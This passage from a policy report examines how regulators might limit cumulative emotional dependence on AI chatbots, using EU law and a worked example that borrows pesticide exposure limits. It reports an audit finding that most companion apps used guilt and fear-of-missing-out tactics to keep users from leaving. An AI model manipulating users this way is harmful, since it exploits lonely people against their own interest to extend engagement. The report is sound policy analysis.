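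The agency traces the gap to laws that focus on identifiable harm to an individual, and to institutions that each supervise only products or services, leaving nobody with a clear mandate to manage long-term effects on society. It compares the situation with early European chemical laws, which dealt with specific substances and proved inadequate for repeated exposure to many chemicals. The EU later adopted a broader system called REACH. For AI, the agency asks regulators to apply Article 5 consistently, improve their access to data and define behavioral influence more clearly under existing law, but does not propose new legislation.

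The argument is strongest for diffuse harm and weaker for harm that accumulates in one person, because recital 29 explicitly covers the latter if the other elements are present. Kommerskollegium also states that large language models do not personalize their output to individual users, which understates the risk from chatbots that remember previous conversations. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about the size of some of these effects, including those of "filter bubbles" that show people mainly what they already believe.

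### Manipulation as a systemic risk

One alternative to the ban is to regulate the underlying models. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation among these risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

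This route suits gradual harm in one respect, because developers have to look for the risk before a regulator can identify a victim. But the code focuses on strategic influence over large populations or important decision-makers. Like Google DeepMind's manipulation level, it fits an election campaign better than one user's growing dependence. The duties also fall on the model's developer, which may not be the company that owns the companion app using the model.

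Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An official said the Commission intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

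### Addictive design

The EU can also regulate the features that keep people using a product. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires services with more than 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce risks from their design, including serious harm to mental well-being. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for activities such as watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards program from the EU later that year. The Commission could act because the program might be addictive, without proving that it had harmed a particular user.

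The Act has two weaknesses in addressing gradual harm from AI. First, Kommerskollegium points out that it sets no enforceable threshold at which a build-up of lawful content triggers action. Second, it applies to online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines, so a stand-alone companion chatbot may fall outside it.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would reach much further. It would apply to any business that targets EU consumers. Services would have to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). This proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From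 Buzzword to Legal Category*).

The proposal would remove several of the obstacles in the companion example. Continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026), so a regulator would not have to find a purchase or another dramatic choice. Personal circumstances could also make someone vulnerable, and these might include a lonely move to a new city if it was serious enough to impair the person's judgment. Breaking one of the new digital fairness rules would automatically be unfair, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so a regulator would not have to prove significant harm.

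The Commission counts small losses in its estimate of the benefits. It expects the measures to prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Across roughly 450 million people, that is about €30 each, too little for most of them to complain about.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights argues that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. That is a particular problem with dependence, because the people who most need an off switch may be the least likely to use it. Lawmakers could require companies to leave such features off until a user turns them on. The Commission has proposed a similar default for virtual currencies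 in games, which would stay off for minors unless a parent approved them.

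## Applying the pesticide method to chatbots, step by step

Regulators assess AI products one at a time, although one person may use several every day. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) is the fullest proposal so far for assessing them together. It treats "low-risk" AI systems as contaminants of the mental environment, much like trace metals in water, which may each be harmless at the level people encounter but harmful in combination over years. The paper gives no numbers, so this section uses an invented example to show what the pesticide method would require for chatbots and where it fails.

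### AI as a contaminant

Šucha describes exposure along five dimensions:

- Frequency: how often a person uses AI systems.
- Duration: how long each episode lasts, and the total over a lifetime.
- Intensity: how actively a system shapes the user's thinking, for example by personalizing what it shows.
- Diversity: how many different AI systems the person uses.
- Developmental timing: the age at which the exposure happens.

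He also distinguishes three ways exposures could combine. Suppose a companion app alone raises a person's score on a loneliness scale by 2 points, and a video feed alone raises it by 1. If the effects are additive, using both raises the score by 3. If they are synergistic, the rise is larger, perhaps 5. If there is a threshold, neither product has a noticeable effect until total exposure passes a critical level, and then the score jumps. A simple sum is right for additive effects but understates synergistic ones. For threshold effects, it helps only if somebody knows the threshold.

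Šucha applies the framework to attention, emotional dependency, social connection, decision-making and identity. In each area he separates documented findings from plausible mechanisms and speculation, and he names results that would count against his hypotheses. For example, his hypothesis about emotional dependency would lose support if long-term studies found no decline in heavy users' ability to regulate their emotions. He considers the evidence strongest for decision-making, where people who rely on GPS navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory. Because this evidence concerns GPS, and much of the rest comes from smartphones and social media, it supports the general idea better than any claim about conversational AI.

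Šucha's main policy proposal is a cumulative impact assessment. Developers would map the other AI systems their users already use, forecast how use will develop, and judge whether a new product could push a population past a critical level of exposure. The mapping requires data that competitors hold, and nobody has found the critical level. Šucha cites lead as a pollutant with no safe level, so it is odd to build an assessment around a safe level for AI.

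He also wants governments to monitor the population by adding standard tests of attention, emotional regulation and social connection to existing surveys such as the PISA school assessments, starting with a pilot of about three years. If the monitoring found no link between AI exposure and these abilities, he says, the case for intensive regulation would weaken. He acknowledges that using technology is a choice, unlike breathing polluted air, and that his hypotheses need controlled studies.

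### An invented allowance for emotional reliance

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator wants to prevent emotional reliance that displaces other support. It finds no harm among people who use a companion app for 180 minutes a day, divides by 3 to protect more sensitive people, and sets a limit of 60 minutes a day. Time on other products counts toward the limit, weighted by how strongly each product fosters this reliance compared with the companion app, just as the EPA converted organophosphates into equivalent amounts of methamidophos.

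| Product | Minutes a day | Weight | Weighted minutes | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 20% |
| Companion app | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 50% |
| Video feed | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | 20% |
| Total | 130 | | 54 | 90% |

This user is within the limit, but the result depends on choices that the regulator could reasonably have made differently. For example, the regulator could have counted sessions instead of minutes and treated the limit as four sessions of 15 minutes. The user's daily total would then be 31 sessions if they opened the assistant 20 times for two minutes each, the feed ten times for six minutes each and the companion app once. It would be three sessions if they spent the same time on each product in a single visit.

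| Change to the calculation | Total | Limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 minutes | 60 | 90% |
| The assistant's weight is 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 62 minutes | 60 | 103% |
| The feed is left out | 42 minutes | 60 | 70% |
| Sessions count, and the user has many short ones | 9 sessions | 4 | 225% |
| Sessions count, and the user has one long session per product | 1.5 sessions | 4 | 38% |
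| The regulator divides by 10 instead of 3 | 54 minutes | 18 | 300% |

The user spends the same 130 minutes in every row. Pesticide regulators face similar choices, but they have evidence that narrows them.

### Naming the harm

For organophosphates, the EPA chose an effect it could measure in every rat, a 10 percent loss of enzyme activity. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on AI-assisted decisions also has a clear marker of overreliance, which is accepting a wrong answer. Emotional support has no such marker, so a limit on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other sources of support or reduces the person's autonomy. They record harm separately because these behaviors often occur without it.

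A regulator could choose either a harm that researchers can count, such as losing contact with friends, or an earlier warning sign. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible warning sign from the four-week trial of ChatGPT that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, the preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither preference changed much.

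The assigned topics had no significant effect on loneliness or contact with other people in that trial. The change in preference may therefore resemble a small loss of enzyme activity, which appears before any illness. But toxicologists know that a large enough loss makes people ill, while nobody has shown that a change in preference leads to isolation.

The same conversations can also help people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that some studies link heavy use of companions to loneliness and dependence, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. The benefit may come before the harm. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, and other research in which continued use deepened lonely users' disconnection from people offline.

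People need small amounts of vitamin A, but large amounts damage the liver, so nutritionists set both a recommended intake and an upper limit. A regulator could likewise judge a chatbot by its net effect on loneliness after several months, counting the relief as well as the harm.

That would still leave some users unclassified. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. No measurement can settle whether they are better off. This step can work for chatbots only if the regulator openly makes a value judgment that the EPA mostly avoided by choosing an enzyme as its measure.

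### Choosing a unit

A milligram of a pesticide is the same substance in every meal, but an hour of AI use may contain a recipe, a quarrel or a confession. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, an analysis from the European think tank CFG, describes how a crude unit damaged research on social media. Most studies measured "screen time", which combined different people, content and habits in one number, so the average effect was bound to look small and disputed, whether or not some users suffered serious harm.

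Milton and colleagues found that young adults who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often but not for longer at a time, which is a reason to measure use in sessions rather than minutes. Those participants also described handing over their learning, decisions and emotional struggles. A count of sessions would show how often they used chatbots but not what they handed over.

The weights are supposed to correct for such differences, but the results in Shi and colleagues suggest assigning them to conversations rather than products. Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT, and only the people who could discuss personal matters changed their preferences much. Suppose half of the example user's 40 minutes with the assistant are personal and count in full, and the rest don't count. The assistant's average weight becomes 0.5, which puts the user over the limit.

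A company could fix this step by sorting conversations by topic automatically, but software would then have to analyze what people discuss to measure their exposure.

### Products that adapt and disappear

A pesticide's active ingredient stays the same for decades, but a chatbot adjusts its replies to each user, and its maker may replace it within months.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow methods from air pollution research and explain why adaptation is a problem. Because a chatbot adapts to its user, daily use is a slightly different treatment for each person, and a trial has no uniform exposure to measure. Li and colleagues describe how adaptation could also strengthen a chatbot's influence. When a user explains why a suggestion was unwelcome, the system can use that explanation in its next attempt, and memory can carry it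 into later sessions.

Researchers can still randomly assign people to the whole product, including the way it adapts to them, and measure its average effect. Drug trials do something similar when doctors adjust each patient's dose under a fixed rule. The limited direct evidence on memory is also reassuring. Kirk and colleagues gave some of their chatbots summaries of each user's earlier conversations. Participants rated those chatbots' memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others, but access to the summaries made little difference to most outcomes. However, the trial lasted only four weeks, and an average can hide harm that adaptation causes to a few people.

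Because chatbots are replaced quickly, the best approach is to regulate a trait instead of a model. For example, a regulator could score a new model on the day of its release, using the warmth scale that Kirk and colleagues applied to 100 models, and compare the score with existing results from human trials on how warmth affects people. It would have to repeat the trials occasionally, because people may respond differently as they get used to AI. The scale also covers only one trait, so a company could make a model less warm but more flattering.

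Frequent updates have one advantage for researchers. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating changes to products and laws as natural experiments, by comparing people's health before and after each change.

### Finding a dose without effect

Toxicologists can raise an animal's dose until it causes harm, but researchers cannot ethically keep people on a companion app until they lose their friends. The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues involved only a few minutes of use a day, so they do not support a figure like the 180 minutes in the example.

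The result also depends on which harm the regulator named. If a change in whom people prefer to confide in counts as harm, five minutes a day on personal topics already had an effect. When every dose in an animal study has an effect, toxicologists often start from the lowest one and divide by an extra factor of up to 10. With another factor of 10 for differences among people, the limit would be:

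5 minutes ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 minutes, or three seconds a day

If the regulator counts only a decline in emotional health as harm, it might treat ten minutes a day as harmless, because Kirk and colleagues found no difference between warm and cold chatbots on that measure. Dividing by 10 would give a limit of one minute a day. Neither number is usable. Fixing this step would require trials that assign people to clearly different amounts of use, including none.

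Even good data might not produce a usable limit if the dose-response curve peaks in the middle, because making the warmest chatbot less warm could then make it more dangerous. Attachment followed this pattern in the British trial, peaking at λ = 0.5.

A regulator could solve this by setting the ceiling below the peak. If no product may exceed λ = 0.2, every legal product is on the rising part of the curve, where less warmth means less attachment. The typical 2025 model, at 0.28, would have to become slightly cooler, and the warmest products would have to drop past the peak. This would work only if the peak is in roughly the same place for different users and models. The peak concerns warmth, and nobody has tested whether harm rises steadily with minutes of use.

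### Uncertainty factors

Chatbot researchers study people directly, so they can drop the EPA's factor for the difference between rats and people. The factor for differences among people is harder to apply. It is meant for cases where sensitive people suffer the same harm at a smaller dose, but Li and colleagues cite research in which social media use was associated with better moods for some teenagers and worse moods for others. Dividing a limit by 10 does not account for an effect that is good for some people and bad for others.

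The size of the factor affects the result more than most of the data do. With a factor of 3, the user in the example is at 90 percent of the limit, and with a factor of 10, at 300 percent. Another factor of 10 for children would reduce the limit from 18 minutes to 1.8, which amounts to a ban.

Regulators could still use these numbers despite their lack of a scientific basis, because the original ones were partly a matter of judgment too. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, notes that regulators chose the factor of 100 for animal studies as a policy decision. But toxicologists have since had decades to compare the resulting limits with what happened to people. A factor for chatbots would be a similar guess, but without that record, so the regulator should present it as a policy choice.

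### Adding up across companies

The EPA adds up exposures to different pesticides only when they share a mechanism, and the three products in the example probably don't. A companion app may cause reliance through attachment, a feed may take up the user's evening, and an assistant may answer questions the user would otherwise have asked a colleague. If the regulator leaves out the feed, the user's total falls to 70 percent of the limit.

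The hazard index is less demanding. Weights of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2 are equivalent to separate daily limits of 200, 60 and 300 minutes, so the index is:

40/200 + 30/60 + 60/300 = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9

The arithmetic gives the same result, but the index is only a screening tool, which is about as much as the evidence could justify for such different products. A sum over chatbots alone is better justified, because researchers can at least score them all on the same trait.

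The method also requires data on how much people use each product, but each company has data only on its own users. To track one person's total use, a regulator would have to link their identity across every service they confide in, creating a record more intimate than anything the EPA holds. For many people, this loss of privacy would be worse than the harm the record was meant to prevent.

The EPA estimated the population's exposure from residue tests and a food survey, without measuring any individual's total. A regulator could similarly ask a sample of people which AI products they had used and for how long, and combine the answers with test scores for each product. Parikh and colleagues warn that people misjudge their own digital habits, so some volunteers would also need to share records from their phones. Sampling would protect the privacy of everyone else. If someone wanted a personal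 total, their phone could calculate it without sending it anywhere.

Adding up the minutes a person spends with chatbots would still miss some of their exposure. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use AI, from ambient exposure, which comes from institutions and other people who use it. Someone who never opens a chatbot may have fewer conversations with friends who now confide in one. Summing therefore works for estimating the population's exposure, less well for chatbots mixed with other media, and badly for policing individuals.

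### Dividing the allowance, and the user's choice

In the example, 6 of the 60 weighted minutes are unused. A new companion app that typical users would open for ten minutes a day would bring the total to 64, or 107 percent of the limit. The EPA could refuse a pesticide use that exceeded the limit like this, because manufacturers need approval before they sell. No agency licenses chatbots in this way.

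Refusing whichever product came last would protect the companies already in the market, even when the newcomer was safer. The Delaney Clause had the same flaw. Pesticide manufacturers often made room for new uses by giving up existing uses of their own products, but competing AI companies have no reason to make room for one another.

Users can also switch between chatbots, so a limit on each product would not keep their total use down. Only a cap on each person would. But people choose to talk to a chatbot, unlike the pesticide residue they get on their grapes, and many adults would reasonably object to a government limit on their conversations. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental regulation as a model for AI, acknowledges that restricting systems that produce information affects free expression in a way that restricting industrial chemicals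 does not.

The best reply is that exposure shapes the choice. Li and colleagues argue that repeated use does not prove a fixed preference, because earlier exchanges may have influenced later ones. In the British trial, a month with warm chatbots made people more interested in AI companionship, and interest was stronger among those who felt sadder when conversations ended. Many users also never decided to seek comfort from an AI. Shi and colleagues give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague and receives a sympathetic answer. They argue that one such good experience makes the next more likely.

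This reply has a limit, because good friends also make people want to see them again, and a preference acquired through use is still the user's own. The argument therefore justifies informing users and restricting what companies may design more than it justifies capping adults' time. The noise rule already works this way, since it penalizes the employer and not the worker. The pesticide law gets much of its force from dividing an allowance, but that step does not carry over to chatbots.

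### Design standards

Some environmental rules don't depend on finding a safe dose. US water law, for example, requires many factories to meet discharge limits based on what good treatment technology can achieve. A design standard for chatbots would similarly depend on whether a company could reasonably build the product to foster less reliance.

Some harmful features are easy to identify. An audit cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye, including appeals to guilt and fear of missing out. These tactics kept people talking longer. Banning them would take little from users, and an inspector could check compliance by trying to end a conversation.

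Shi and colleagues propose standards that would also cover general assistants. Companies would not train or reward systems for time spent in emotional conversations. Their chatbots would tell users when a practical conversation had turned into emotional support, and would periodically suggest sharing the problem with a friend, relative or professional. Companies would also have to limit how much a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next.

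Of these proposals, the memory limit has weak support, since access to earlier conversations made little difference in the British trial. The limit on warmth has more support, because people became more attached to the warm versions but found them no more helpful. No trial has tested any of the proposed notices. A company could test one within weeks, which is a good reason to require evidence that a notice works before making it universal.

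### As low as reasonably achievable

Radiation protection uses a principle that also needs no threshold. Since the 1950s, regulators have assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Operators must therefore keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", reducing it further whenever the reduction is worth the cost.

A chatbot company could apply the pesticide method by comparing several versions of a model and releasing the one that creates the least attachment among those users find equally helpful. It would have to measure attachment directly, because a version with a cooler tone is not always safer.

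The principle is weaker where exposure brings a benefit. A lonely person might lose comfort if companies reduced emotional support as far as they could, and nobody has shown that every minute of chatbot use adds some risk. The principle fits best where a feature increases reliance without helping the user, such as a chatbot making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. "Reasonably" is also vague, and a company will tend to find reductions unreasonable when they cost it revenue.

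The principle is politically vulnerable too. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the principle and the assumption behind it, and to adopt "determinate radiation limits" within 18 months. The commission had rejected petitions to abandon the assumption in 2021. According to the essay, the order cited no new evidence. The default assumption about low doses largely determines how strict the rules will be, so AI companies would have strong reasons to contest any default for chatbots.

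### Monitoring the population

Monitoring is the most useful part of Šucha's proposal, because a government can start it without knowing how much exposure is too much. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. Companies' own data cannot replace such a survey, because they leave out people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on company data to studying smoking only through people who buy cigarettes.

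They outline a better study that would recruit teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression, record their chatbot use for a year through questionnaires and app logs, and count new cases of depression. It would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships. Even so, teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to chatbots before their depression is recorded, which could make chatbots look like the cause. Comparing places that change their rules at different times would help with this problem. China's two-hour reminder, in force since July 2026, offers one chance to do so.

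Researchers also need companies' data on how people use their products. Parikh and colleagues suggest registries of AI exposure, modeled on systems for reporting drug side effects, and secure data access that protects users' privacy. CFG argues that governments should make access for independent researchers mandatory now, instead of suing for it later as they did with social media. In Europe, the Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to large platforms' data, but CFG describes its implementation as slow and contested.

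A serious weakness of monitoring is that it detects harm after people have suffered it, so it works best alongside design rules that reduce the obvious risks in the meantime. National averages may also barely move while a minority gets much worse, so a survey needs enough participants to track the most isolated users separately.

### What risk regulation leaves out

Kaminski, a law professor, thinks risk regulation for AI may often be good enough, but she worries about what lawmakers lose when they treat harms as risks to manage. Lawmakers who do this usually assume that people will use a technology and look for ways to make it safer. The chatbot allowance has this bias, because it sets how many minutes a child may spend with a virtual partner. China considered whether companies should offer minors virtual partners at all, and decided that they should not.

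Risk regulation also works best on harms that officials can count. They might count lost sleep and fewer visits to friends, but probably not a loss of dignity or autonomy. Risk regulation can also overlook people who differ from the average, since risk analysts have often used a typical adult white man as their standard. This criticism applies less to pesticide law than to most risk regulation, because the EPA must set limits that protect infants and children. It would apply fully to a chatbot limit based on trials of paid adult volunteers.

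Kaminski also worries that experts can make policy decisions look like scientific ones. The invented limit of 60 minutes looks precise, but it came from a choice of harm, a guess about a harmless dose and a factor of 3. In 1983, the National Research Council recommended a partial remedy, keeping the scientific assessment of a risk separate from the decision about how much of it to accept. For chatbots, scientists could report how different amounts and kinds of use affect people, and elected officials or an accountable agency would then choose and defend the limit.

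Finally, risk regulation usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect. Someone who became isolated while using 90 percent of the allowance would have no claim under the limit itself, and the company would cite its compliance in court. A federal limit might also block the lawsuit. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device displaced a patient's claims under state law. A legislature that set standards for chatbots could avoid this by stating in the statute that compliance does not bar a claim for damages.
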